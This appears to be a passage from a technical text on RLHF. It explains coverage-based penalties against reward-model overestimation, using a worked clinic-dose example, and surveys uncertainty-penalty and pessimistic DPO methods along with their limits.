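High accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't rule out overestimation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this test covers responses people have already compared, while optimization moves the language model toward responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data.

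### Penalties that grow with distance from the data

The usual defense in RLHF is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze a related penalty that depends directly on coverage. For a policy that picks one response $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, they define

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\mu(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

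and choose the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat r(x,\pi(x))\big]-\eta\,\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is an upper bound on the reward model's root-mean-square error over the logged responses. It excludes any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, since that error can't affect the choice between them.

The square root comes from the largest error the model could make on a single response. If a response makes up 1% of the data, its squared error gets only 1% of the weight in the average, so its error can be up to $\sqrt{1/0.01-1}$, or about 9.9, times the typical error.

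The clinic's doses are an example of the effect. If we use the observed success rates of A, B and C as predictions, the typical error, calculated from the true rates, is 0.083.

| Dose | Observed rate | Multiple of $\eta$ deducted | Penalized score | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.67 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 9.9 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The penalty puts the doses in the right order. It is infinite for D, which has a logging probability of zero. Lee and colleagues prove that the regret of the penalized choice is at most $2\eta\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. As with the earlier regret guarantee, the logs need to cover only the best policy well. For the clinic's three recorded doses, the bound is 0.06. The bound for choosing by the highest prediction is 1.7, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1.

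The analyst must know both the logging probabilities and a valid $\eta$. Lee and colleagues warn that $\eta$ must include the error from a reward model that can't represent the true rewards, and that a worst-case allowance for this error may be far too large. Training on pairs of responses can reduce the error. A pointwise loss fits each response's score, while a pairwise loss fits the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so any shift shared by all the scores for a prompt cancels out. In their experiment with 512 labeled responses per prompt, the pairwise loss reduced regret by 10% to 24%, depending on which model supplied the rewards. Pointwise training can still be better when the scores have no such shifts and the data contain few informative pairs.

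The formula has the same problem as importance weights for whole responses. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the formula would multiply $\eta$ by about $10^{30}$. The penalty makes sense for a short list of candidates or a few tools, but not for free text.

Practical methods therefore measure how unfamiliar a response is to a network instead of how improbable it was. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. The second network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so best-of-N sampling subtracts $\lambda$ times its squared error from the predicted reward. With $\lambda=1$, a response with a predicted reward of 0.9 and a squared error of 0.5 scores 0.4, and loses to one with a predicted reward of 0.7 and a squared error of 0.1, which scores 0.6. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for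 Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes distance from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning, and weights that distance more heavily in directions where those responses varied little.

Other methods train several reward models and lower the reward where their predictions diverge. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for predicting a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. Some methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), earlier pessimistic versions of these methods required rough knowledge of which model had produced the data, but the version it proposes does not.

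The penalty uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, so it does nothing when a reward model misjudges an ordinary response, such as a fluent answer containing a false fact. A penalized score therefore isn't necessarily a lower bound on the true value.

The penalty also lowers the scores of good but unusual responses. A short, correct proof by a method that nobody used in the training data may score lower than a familiar proof with a gap. The same problem arises in the clinic example if the rarely used dose C was really the best. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice depends less on the predicted reward and more on resemblance to old responses, until optimization brings no improvement at all. Developers who can pay for new labels can instead generate the responses that the reward model rates highest, have people judge them, and refit the model, which corrects the overestimates without ruling out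 everything unfamiliar.
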